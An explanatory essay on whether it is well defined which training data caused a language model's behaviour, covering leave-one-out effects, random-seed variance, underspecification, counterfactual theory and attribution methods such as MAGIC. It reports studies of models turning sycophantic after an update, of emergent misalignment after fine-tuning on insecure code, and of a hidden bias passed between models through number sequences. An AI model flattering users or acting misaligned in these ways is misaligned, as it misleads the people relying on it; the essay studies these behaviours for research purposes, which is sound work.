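# Whether It Is Well Defined Which Training Data Caused a Model's Behaviour

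## What it means to trace a behaviour to training data

Training data attribution estimates how much particular training examples, or groups of them, contributed to something a trained model does, such as giving a wrong answer, reciting a fact, or habitually flattering users. Researchers usually frame this as a counterfactual question, asking how the model would behave if those examples had been missing from its training data. In *A Survey of Data Attribution*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) break the task into three choices: which behaviour to explain, which units of data to credit (single tokens, documents, whole collections), and how to measure the data's influence on the behaviour. The uses they list include copyright compliance and diagnosing fabricated answers.

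Whether the counterfactual has a definite answer is less obvious than it looks. Training involves chance, and the same data can produce different models.

### How training turns data into a model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside the function. Modern generative models have between a billion and a trillion parameters, according to *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026).

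Training is a search for good values of these numbers, and the search needs a score. The loss is a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse; for a language model it is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The gradient lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Moving all the parameters a small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss:

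θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The procedure starts from random parameters, then repeatedly draws a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient on that batch and takes one step. An example affects the model only through the steps in which it appears, and its effect at each step depends on the parameters produced by all the earlier steps.

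A training run is one execution of this procedure, including its random choices. The seed is the number that fixes those choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much the final loss varied with these choices, using a model of 300 million parameters, 200 million tokens of text and five runs for each arrangement. The standard deviation of the final loss was about 0.0082 when both the starting parameters and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting parameters varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Either source of randomness therefore produces most of the variation by itself. The differences are small, but the loss is an average over a lot of text, and two models with nearly the same loss can still answer a particular question differently.

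Developers train models in stages, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. Pre-training takes weeks or months and produces a base model, which has learned to predict text from an immense general collection. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to imitate example answers to instructions from a much smaller dataset. Preference training uses comparisons or ratings of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and each update makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests, or from human ratings, in which case reinforcement learning is one way of doing preference training.

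Each training stage has its own data and starts from the parameters the previous stage produced. The "training data" of a released model is therefore several collections, which may include text the model generated during training.

### Why developers ask

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or candour. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI suspected that this signal favoured agreeable answers, and that the changes together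 had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

That was an early assessment by the developer, not the result of an experiment that isolated the cause. It did not need to be more, since the rollback removed the whole update at once. A developer who wants to keep the rest of an update has to be choosier, and the right repair depends on where the flattery came from:

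- If flattering example answers taught the habit during supervised fine-tuning, the developer can delete or rewrite them.
- If raters rewarded agreement, deleting example answers leaves the pressure in place, and the rating scheme has to change.
- If the habit was already there before either of these, the developer has to go back and change an earlier stage.

Researchers disagree about which of these situations is the usual one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) draws on findings that some kinds of sycophancy increase during preference training, perhaps because the ratings favour agreeable answers, and proposes a change to that training that prevents the increase. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, attribute most of the sycophancy to earlier training. They ran three sycophancy tests on three openly documented models whose developers had released a copy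 after each training stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

The averages combine tests on which scores rose most at different stages. On a test of social flattery, the score of the model OLMo 3 rose from 52.9% after pre-training to 83.9% after supervised fine-tuning, and then only to 87.9% after preference training. On a test of agreement with users' opinions, the same model's largest increase came at the end, from 81.8% to 93.5%, after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

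Part of the dispute may come from treating sycophancy as one thing. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured two behaviours in 13 copies from five model families. The first was deferring to a claim placed in the question. All the base models already did this, and they gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable source's. The second, dropping a correct answer when the user objects in conversation, was largely absent from base models but present in every model that had gone through the later stages. A developer would therefore have to repair a different stage for each behaviour.

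Comparisons of this kind show when a behaviour appears, but not which examples produced it or whether it would have appeared without them. Yang and colleagues scored each training dataset by how strongly it activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy. Fine-tuning datasets scored highest, but the researchers call this evidence suggestive, not causally definitive. Deletion can also have effects beyond the deleted text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which removing some personal information from the training data led a model to memorise more of the personal information that remained.

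Reading through the data for suspicious passages can't replace attribution either. In emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, so the examples responsible may look nothing like the behaviour that worries the developer. Barez and colleagues cite a case in which one model picked up another's hidden bias by training on number sequences the other had produced, and no text search for the bias would have found those sequences.

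### The leave-one-out effect

Any attribution starts from a measurement, the number computed from a trained model that stands for the behaviour to be explained. For sycophancy, a developer might put 1,000 questions to the model, each accompanied by a user's mistaken opinion, and record the share of answers that endorse the mistake. Write m for this measurement, D for the full training set and z for one example in it. The leave-one-out effect of z is

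m(model trained on D) − m(model trained on D without z)

If the model trained on everything endorses 31.0% of the mistakes and the model trained without z endorses 30.6%, the effect of z is 0.4 percentage points. A positive number means that z increased the behaviour. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect this way and extends the definition to groups of examples that a developer removes together.

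The notation assumes that training on D always produces the same parameters. Suppose the developer trains on the full data again with another seed, and this time the model endorses 29.0% of the mistakes. Subtracting the same 30.6% now gives −1.6 points, so z appears to have reduced sycophancy. The results differ because "model trained on D" describes both full-data models, and the formula does not specify which to use.

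It also doesn't specify the rest of the procedure. The developer has to choose the learning rate, the number of steps and, if the model is trained in stages, which stages to rerun. If z is a pre-training document, the developer could rerun pre-training without it and then repeat all the later stages, or could compare only the base models trained with and without z. The two experiments may well give different effects.

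### Three ways to estimate an effect

An influence function estimates the effect of giving one training example slightly less weight, using the trained model's gradients and the curvature of its loss. It requires no retraining, so Anthropic could apply it to models of up to 52 billion parameters in the work behind *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023).

A datamodel is a simple function, usually linear, that predicts the measurement from a list of the examples in the training set. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, fit the function to the results, and interpret each coefficient as the influence of one example.

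Retraining-based attribution measures the effect directly, by changing the data and training again. The compute required grows quickly. An experiment in *LoRIF* (2026) used a small language model and just 1,024 training sequences, but it took 2,550 runs to measure the effect of removing each of 50 sequences separately under 50 seeds.

Doing the same for all 1,024 sequences would have taken 51,250 runs. Nobody can do this for a large model, so researchers mostly rely on estimates. An estimate can be right or wrong only if there is a definite quantity for it to approximate.

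### When the question has an answer

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a well-posed problem: a solution exists, there is only one, and it changes continuously with the starting conditions, so tiny changes in them don't make it jump. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. Hadamard was thinking of the equations of physics, but his conditions apply to attribution with little change.

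The question "Which data made the model sycophantic?" has no answer until it specifies what to compare. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that an influence is defined only relative to a behaviour, a change to the data and a training process that turns the change into a new model. The choice of change matters because adding an example and removing it do not simply have opposite effects. Anthropic's 2023 account concerns the effect of adding a copy of an example, whereas the leave-one-out effect is the effect of removing it. Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of change using a simple classifier of clothing pictures whose loss has exactly one lowest point, so chance could not affect where training ended up. They computed the exact effects of removing examples and of giving them extra weight, and the two rankings of the examples differed. Both rankings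 were correct, since they measured the effects of different changes.

A fully specified question about which training data caused a behaviour should have one answer. Ordinary training does not meet this condition, because many parameter settings fit the same data and random choices during training help determine which one a run reaches. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that the trained model is better understood as a random variable, a quantity with a spread of possible values, than as a function of the data. More training does not necessarily narrow this spread. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models that differed only in their seeds. The predictions became more similar early in training and then diverged. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did.

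A developer can still get a single answer by using the same random choices to train both models being compared, or by averaging the effect over many seeds. The two results can differ, because an example may have a large effect in one run and almost none on average.

**Continuity.** Hadamard's last condition concerns arbitrarily small changes, but training examples can only be removed whole. Influence functions get round this by gradually reducing an example's weight from its full value towards zero. In practice, the condition requires stability. The effect of z should stay roughly the same if the developer swaps one unrelated document, slightly changes the learning rate or moves to chips that round numbers differently. Even rounding is a practical concern. Deng and colleagues count the limits of computer arithmetic among the sources of randomness in training, along with the starting parameters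 and the batches. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites the leave-one-out effect's high sensitivity to such retraining noise as one reason to doubt whether it is the right target.

An effect that varies between training runs is a poor guide to fixing a model. After a developer deletes the top-ranked examples and retrains, the new model will usually also differ from the old one in seed, data mix and perhaps hardware, so the flattery may return even though its supposed cause is gone.

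## Why the data do not settle which model results

"These examples made the model sycophantic" sounds like a statement that must be either true or false. A short argument suggests that it is often neither:

1. To say that certain training data caused a behaviour is to say something about how the model would have behaved if the developer had trained it without them.
2. The remaining data and the loss do not fix which model that training would have produced.
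3. The models it might have produced differ in the behaviour at issue.
4. The claim therefore has no single truth value as asked. It is true in comparison with some of those models and false in comparison with others.

If the argument holds, better measurement cannot rescue the claim, because there is nothing definite to measure until someone says which model they mean.

A critic could reject premise 1 by saying that the examples caused the flattery in a different sense, namely that the steps computed from them raised the sycophancy score during the actual training run. That is a fact about one run and involves no comparison with a second model. But anyone who wants to repair a model needs the meaning in premise 1, because they need to know whether deleting the examples would have helped. The run's history doesn't settle this, since other data might have raised the score just as much without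 the examples.

Premise 2 is largely mathematical, and a model with two parameters is enough to show why it holds. Premise 3 is an empirical claim about particular behaviours, and the evidence on it is mixed.

### A model with two parameters

A linear model with two weights predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2 for the input (x1, x2). It has one training point, the input (1, 1) with target 2. The loss is the squared error, (w1 + w2 − 2)², which is zero whenever the weights add up to 2. The behaviour to be explained is the prediction for the input (1, 0), which is w1. The model can fit the training point perfectly with any value of w1.

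Gradient descent nevertheless reaches one particular perfect fit. The loss has the same slope in both weights, so every step changes them by the same amount and the difference between them stays fixed. With a small enough learning rate, training ends at the perfect fit closest to where it started. *Direction Matters* (Wu, Braverman and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule for linear models with many perfect fits. Every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights keep their starting values in any direction at right angles to all of those inputs.

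If the developer removes the training point, there is nothing left to learn from and the weights stay where they began. Three starting points give three different effects:

| Starting weights | Weights after training | Prediction at (1, 0) with the point | Prediction without it | Effect of the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| (3, −1) | (3, −1) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |

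The same training point can raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on where training starts. Training from (0, 0) and from (2, 2) produces identical models, so examining the finished weights cannot reveal whether the effect was +1 or −1.

In general, starting weights of (a, b) give an effect of 1 − (a + b)/2. The average effect over random starts centred on zero is +1, but the effect in a single run can be negative. If each starting weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this happens for about 8% of starts.

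The effect of removing a point can depend on the starting weights even when other training data remain. Suppose the developer also has the input (1, −1) with target 0. The two points allow only one perfect fit, (1, 1), and training reaches it from every start. If the developer removes the original point, the new one requires only that the two weights be equal. The weights then don't move from (0, 0), go from (3, −1) to (1, 1), and don't move from (2, 2). The predictions at (1, 0) are 0, 1 and 2, so the effects of the original point are +1, 0 and −1, as before.

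In this example, the full data determine the model completely, but the effect of removing a point is still undetermined. So a developer who retrains several times on all the data and gets the same behaviour each time has not shown that a deletion would have one definite effect. Premise 2 is about the model trained without the deleted data, so testing it requires training runs that leave those data out.

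Changing the loss can remove the freedom. If the developer adds a small penalty on the squares of the weights and trains until the loss stops falling, the model with the original point ends very near (1, 1) and the model with no data ends at (0, 0), whatever weights they started with. The effect is then always just under +1. The clothing classifier that Li and colleagues used has such a penalty, which let them compute exact effects. In a neural network, where layers multiply one another's outputs, the same penalty does not generally leave a single best setting of the weights.

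Developers usually stop training before the loss stops falling, so the way the weights approach a solution also affects which model results. Wu and colleagues proved that, at moderately large learning rates, training on small random batches approaches the solution from a different direction than training on all the data at once. Stopping both a little early therefore produces different models, even if the data, the loss and the starting weights are the same.

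### Which differences between parameters matter

A neural network always has many parameter settings that fit its data equally well, but some of the differences between them are harmless because they don't affect the network's outputs. In a layer of hidden units, for example, each unit computes a number from the input and passes it on. Swapping two of these units, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of parameters but leaves every output the same. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) collect many such symmetries in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. If a network's units output the larger of zero and their input, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the outputs unchanged. In a language model's attention layers, changes to one weight matrix can similarly cancel changes to another.

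None of this makes an attribution question ambiguous. The measurement depends on what the model outputs, and two models that always give the same outputs get the same measurement. A layer of 1,000 interchangeable units has an astronomical number of orderings, and they all flatter the user equally often. (Continuous symmetries such as the doubling and halving do cause trouble for influence functions, since they leave the loss with flat directions and the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives, with no inverse.)

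Rescaling weights without changing the function they compute does not affect a finished model's behaviour, but it can change how the model responds to further training. Suppose a model multiplies its input x by two weights, u and v, to predict u·v·x. The settings u = 1, v = 1 and u = 2, v = ½ compute the same function. But a small training step on the same new example, with the same learning rate, changes the product u·v by an amount proportional to u² + v², which is 2 for the first setting and 4.25 for the second. The two models would therefore respond differently to the same fine-tuning.

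Premise 3 depends on a different kind of multiplicity, in which models that fit the training data equally well give different outputs on inputs for which those data do not determine the output. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to a training procedure that can return many models that do equally well on held-out data (examples kept back from training) drawn from the same source as the training data. The paper compares this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which is exactly the situation of the two-parameter model.

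One of their examples was a standard epidemic model, in which early case counts show only how fast infections are growing. That rate depends on how readily the disease spreads and how long people stay infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with ten days of infectiousness gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.4 with five days. Settings that fit the early data equally well could predict peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, and the forecast depended on where the fitting procedure had started.

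The same researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary test pictures the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The researchers also made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, from five pre-training runs with 20 fine-tuning runs each, and used them to score how similar two sentences were. The versions' scores all had similar correlations with human ratings, between 0.87 and 0.90. But how much a version relied on gender stereotypes depended partly on chance. The correlation between a version's gender associations for various jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

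D'Amour and colleagues were worried about whether models would be dependable once deployed, and did not remove any data. Their results show that premises 2 and 3 can both be true in ordinary training, at least for the models of 2020.

### How much the candidates differ

Researchers have since studied many more behaviours, and some hardly vary with the seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pre-training runs to Pythia, an open family of language models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. Performance and training dynamics were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Stability also varies within a single model, depending on the type of word being predicted. In Fehlauer and colleagues' comparison of seeds, predictions of frequent words and of grammatical words such as "the" became alike faster and more reliably than predictions of rare words and content words. The data contain many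 examples of common words, which leaves little room for models trained with different seeds to differ in how they predict them.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs that fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model on the same data to make it reason in Greek, with only the seed changed. The seed affected some behaviours much more than others. All three runs scored 1.00 for reasoning in Greek, and the average length of the reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. But accuracy varied more between seeds than it did under any change to the data or training recipe in the project, and the share of answers that never gave a result in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. After seeing this spread, the researchers withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. They estimated that confirming their largest effect on accuracy, 6.3 percentage points, would take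 about 11 seeds for each version of the data.

In that experiment, the claim that the dataset made the model reason in Greek held under every seed tried, but a single run could not show whether the change to the data made the model more accurate. The same models satisfied premise 3 for the language of their reasoning but not for their accuracy.

Much larger differences can stay hidden until a later stage of training. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pre-trained 278 small language models on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities. Only the starting parameters and the order of the data varied, and the final losses all fell within a 5% band. They fine-tuned every model to give the angle between two lines that each joined a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities lay in the Americas or all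 four lay elsewhere, and the test mixed the two groups. Test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and 216 of the models scored no higher than the researchers' threshold for chance.

Nothing visible beforehand reliably predicted which models would succeed. Of the 27 models with the lowest pre-training loss, only two were among the 15 best. Changing the fine-tuning seed made little difference except to models near the borderline, so the outcome depended mostly on the pre-trained model. To find out what in the pre-trained model mattered, Yang and Park trained two poor models to imitate a good one. Imitating its outputs did not help, but imitating its internal representation of the cities raised their test accuracy to 27% and 28%.

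The effect of the fine-tuning data therefore depended on facts about the earlier model that were barely visible in its outputs. The task was artificial, and the researchers designed the fine-tuning examples so that they did not determine how the model should handle the mixed cases. They got a similar result in two small Pythia models, where copying a strong run's internal representation into a weak run improved the weak run's answers to questions that take two steps of reasoning.

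### Emergent misalignment under different seeds

None of these measurements is a safety problem in itself. Emergent misalignment is a better test of premise 3 because researchers already explain it with attribution claims, such as "The insecure code made the model misaligned."

Schreiber and Goldstein, in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), tested that claim on 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on code with security holes and another on secure code, then gave both 240 unfinished sentences such as "To gain more influence over humans, I would". A separate model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. The researchers used two seeds and measured the effect of the insecure code as the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's.

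Only two of the twelve models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds, while three showed one with a single seed and six showed none. The twelfth had results for only one seed. The table lists the five models with some effect and one that Schreiber and Goldstein counted as having none. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the insecure code made no difference, and a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

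| Model | Effect with one seed | Effect with the other seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) |

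An effect can be significant with one seed and not with another even though the two effects hardly differ, so "two out of twelve" does not prove that emergent misalignment is a matter of chance. Llama-3.1-70B missed the significance threshold by 0.001. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the published p-values imply standard errors of roughly 1.1 and 0.9. The difference between its two effects, 0.95, is therefore smaller than the standard error of that difference, about 1.4, and could be due entirely to noise in the scoring.

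The best sign of a real difference between seeds comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the summary counts as unaffected. The insecure code seems to have made this model slightly worse with one seed and slightly better with the other. The gap is small, at 0.7 on a scale of 10. It is about 2.8 standard errors, but among 11 pairs, at least one gap that large would appear by chance about one time in twenty.

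The length of training had a clearer effect than the seed. Misalignment appeared late, usually after the model had learned most of the skill of writing insecure code. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the last checkpoint without a significant effect was at step 8 of 40, when the model had acquired at least 93% of that skill. In Qwen3-235B, the last such checkpoint was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. So whether the insecure code caused misalignment in a model can depend on when the developer stopped training, even if the seed makes no difference to the final result.

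Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), looked for the differences that premise 3 requires. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell, hoping to steer some runs to a different solution. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss was also better aligned, which would be a sign of success, and recorded the largest such gap in alignment they could find.

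The largest gap between two runs was 16 or 17 points out of 100 with 24 test questions, but it shrank steadily as the researchers added questions, and with 200 or more it was between 1.5 and 4.1 points. Most of the apparent difference was noise from the small test. Even the remaining gap is more likely to overstate the typical difference than to understate it, because the researchers searched all their runs for the most favourable pair. How closely a run fitted the bad advice largely predicted how misaligned it became.

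Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. The runs may all have reached the same solution, in which case premise 2 did not apply here, or they may have reached different solutions that all misbehave, in which case premise 2 holds and premise 3 fails. The difference does not matter for attribution, because every candidate gives nearly the same answer.

That is evidence against the four-step argument, but only from one model and one dataset. The researchers varied the schedule and fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters. Failing to find a better-aligned solution nearby doesn't show that none exists.

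The two studies of emergent misalignment conflict less than they appear to. When the data have a strong effect, as in DeepSeek-V3.1 or the model trained on financial advice, it shows up in every run, but when the effect is weak, its size and perhaps its direction are uncertain. Yang and Park's borderline models fit this pattern, since only they were sensitive to the fine-tuning seed.

Both investigations also started every comparison from an existing pre-trained model, so they varied only the last part of training, which takes the least compute. In Yang and Park's experiment, the larger differences came from pre-training, and the five pre-training runs of BERT also differed systematically in their reliance on gender stereotypes. Agreement between fine-tuning runs is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if the developer had repeated the whole training process.

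### Unknown answers and unfinished questions

Calling an attribution question ill-posed can be a way of giving up too early, because an answer may be missing for quite different reasons.

Sometimes a training point has a definite effect that nobody knows. Suppose an engineer trains the two-parameter model from (2, 2) and then loses the record of those starting values. The training point lowered the prediction by 1, but someone who has only the finished weights could equally conclude that it raised the prediction by 1. Better records would settle the matter. In large models, the obstacle is more often the computation required. If a laboratory has recorded every random choice in a pre-training run, the effect of deleting one document with those choices held fixed can be definite, yet computing it exactly can still take a second pre-training run.

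More often, the question is incomplete. "What did the training point do?" has an answer once we add "starting from (0, 0)" or "on average over starts centred on zero". Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that attribution methods usually predict the average behaviour of newly trained models, and that asking about one specific model requires holding the random choices in its training fixed.

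Besides the random choices, the question must specify which effect on the model is being measured. When Li and colleagues ranked their clothing pictures by the effect of one further training step, the ranking was almost unrelated to the one from letting the model settle at a new minimum. They conclude from such cases that disagreement between two methods proves at least one is wrong only if both were answering the same fully specified question.

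The training point has no single effect independent of the starting weights, because its effect is +1, 0 or −1 depending on those weights. Similarly, there may be no answer to what share of a model's sycophancy a dataset causes unless the question specifies how the developer trains on it.

Some claims are still true however their unstated details are filled in. The insecure code made DeepSeek-V3.1 more misaligned with both seeds. If the same happens with other seeds, "the insecure code made it worse" is true without further qualification, and only the question of how much worse needs to be made more precise. However, two seeds are weak evidence that the effect has the same direction with other seeds. In the two-parameter model, about 8% of random starts reverse the effect, but two runs would still both show a positive effect about 85% of the time.

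## Holding one training run's random choices fixed

In single-run attribution, a developer completes an attribution question by asking it about one particular run. The developer keeps that run's starting parameters, data order and every other random choice, changes only the data, and asks how this model would have turned out. In the two-parameter model, this means specifying a starting point such as (2, 2), from which the training point has an effect of −1.

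Keeping the original run's random choices needs justification, because a new run with new random choices could also train without the deleted data. Philosophers have long disagreed about what to hold fixed when imagining that something had gone differently.

### Closest worlds and background conditions

The philosopher David Lewis proposed that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C holds in all the closest possible worlds where A happens. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the closest ones are those most similar to the actual world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes an objection that Kit Fine raised in 1975. Suppose President Nixon had a button that launched nuclear missiles. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and a short circuit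 stops the launch is much more like ours than a world at war, so Lewis's account would make that claim false. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking kinds of similarity. The most important is avoiding large breaches of the laws of nature, and the next is making the region that exactly matches the actual world as large as possible. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing.

The same correction applies to training. If the closest run were the one whose finished model most resembled the actual model, hardly any example would seem to have an effect. If closeness is instead measured by how long the runs match exactly, the closest run keeps the same random choices. Suppose the deleted example z first appeared at step 400,000. A run with the same choices matches the original exactly for 399,999 steps, whereas a run with a new seed differs from the start.

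Lewis's ranking is less helpful about random choices that come after z. Suppose you decline a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. It is natural to say that you would have won if you had bet. This assumes that the toss would have had the same result, even though it came after you declined. Sidney Morgenbesser pointed out cases of this kind, and Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of them. Keeping the later batches as they were likewise holds fixed random choices that came after z.

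In *Structural counterfactuals* (2013), the computer scientist Judea Pearl gives a more definite procedure. It starts from a set of equations and some background conditions that together determine everything else. To evaluate a counterfactual, one infers the background conditions from what actually happened, changes the equations just enough to make the supposition true, and works out the result. For a training run, the developer recovers the random choices from the records, removes z and trains again.

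Training fits this account unusually well, because the training program is the set of equations. A developer with complete records can repeat the same run with and without a training example, whereas Pearl notes that nobody can test the same patient both with and without a treatment.

If the records are missing, the first step gives only probabilities, and examining the finished model may not improve them. In the two-parameter model with random starts, the effect depends on the sum of the starting weights, but the finished weights determine only their difference. The chance of a negative effect is therefore still about 8% after examining the finished weights.

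### Separating chance from error

Ilyas and Engstrom use a standard decomposition to show what fixing the random choices achieves. Let f be the measurement after training on a given dataset, and p an attribution method's prediction of it. Averaging over seeds,

average of (p − f)² = (p − average of f)² + average of (f − average of f)²

The first term on the right is reducible error, which a better method could remove. The second comes from the randomness of training, and no method that uses only the data can remove it.

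Suppose training on some dataset gives a sycophancy score of 31% or 29% with equal probability. The best single prediction, 30%, has an average squared error of 1. A prediction of 33% has an average squared error of 10, of which 9 is reducible. Once the developer fixes the random choices, f has only one value, so the second term is zero and a perfect prediction is possible in principle.

### Differentiating through the whole run

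Unrolled differentiation estimates z's effect without a second training run by tracking how slightly reducing z's weight would have changed every later step.

Suppose training multiplies z's part of each update by 1 − ε, so that ε = 0 is ordinary training and ε = 1 removes z. The response, r, is the rate at which the parameters change as ε rises from zero. It starts at zero, because the starting parameters do not depend on the data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a rule for updating it at each step:

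r(t+1) = (I − ηH(t)) r(t) + (η/B) g(t)

η is the learning rate, B is the batch size, H(t) is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch, and I is the identity matrix. The vector g(t) is the gradient of z's own loss if z is in the batch, and zero otherwise. The first term carries forward the effect of z's earlier appearances, which the curvature of the loss may shrink or enlarge. The second term adds the effect of z's appearance in the current batch.

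A model with a single weight w illustrates the rule. The loss on each example is ½(w − target)², the learning rate is 0.5, the starting weight is 0, and each batch contains one example. The Hessian is 1, so each step halves the existing response.

| Step | Example | w after the step | Response after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z, with target 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | another example, with target 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
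| 3 | z again | 1.25 | −1 |

From the final response of −1, the method predicts that removing z would lower w from 1.25 to 0.25. The true value without z is 0, because w starts at 0 and the only remaining example has target 0. The prediction is more accurate for a smaller change. If z keeps half its weight, the method predicts 0.75 and the true value is 0.69. The error arises because z's first appearance changes the gradient at its second, so w is not a linear function of z's weight.

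*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out that unrolled differentiation does not require training to converge to a minimum and can capture the effects of batch order. Influence functions ignore batch order, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation after long enough training.

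### How MAGIC works

The rule above follows one training example at a time, which is impractical for a dataset of millions. MAGIC, the method that Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, works backwards and gets the effects of all the examples on one measurement together:

1. Give every training example a weight of 1, which multiplies its loss whenever it appears. A weight of 0 removes the example.
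2. Train the model with all random choices fixed. Then go back from the last step to the first, calculating how the final measurement depends on the parameters at each step and, through them, on the weights of the examples in that batch. Adding the contributions from all the steps gives the exact gradient, which has one number for each training example.
3. To predict the effect of removing a group of examples, add up their numbers and reverse the sign.

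The gradient is exact, but the prediction in the last step is a straight-line approximation, with the same kind of error as in the one-weight example.

Going backwards through training requires the parameters from every step, and storing them all would take far too much space. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) instead save the parameters at a few points and rerun short stretches of training to recover the rest. This works only if a rerun reproduces the original exactly, so MAGIC needs fixed random choices to calculate an effect as well as to define it.

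Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random 1% subsets of the data, retraining with the same random choices, and comparing the predicted and actual losses on test items. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, where 1 means the predictions put the retrained models in exactly the right order. For ResNet-9, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 small pictures, MAGIC scored 0.96, while earlier methods scored 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on example answers to instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate when the researchers removed larger shares of the data, up to 20%.

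A separate implementation gave similar results. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, and checked predictions for 50 test passages against 400 retrained models. MAGIC scored 0.983. SOURCE, which approximates unrolled differentiation by dividing training into a few segments, scored 0.387, and two kinds of influence function scored 0.257 and 0.184.

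Part of the gap may come from the kind of mismatch that Li and colleagues warn about, since the earlier methods are designed to estimate average behaviour, but these tests compared their estimates with retrained versions of one run. MAGIC's scores do not have this problem because it is designed to estimate the behaviour of a single run.

Random removal also differs from what a developer would do, which is to delete the highest-scoring examples. Quirke and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had heavily filtered its earlier training data. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly biosecurity text, and used MAGIC to score each token's contribution to its performance on biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. The ranking was clearly useful,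 but this comparison does not test whether MAGIC predicted the size of the change.

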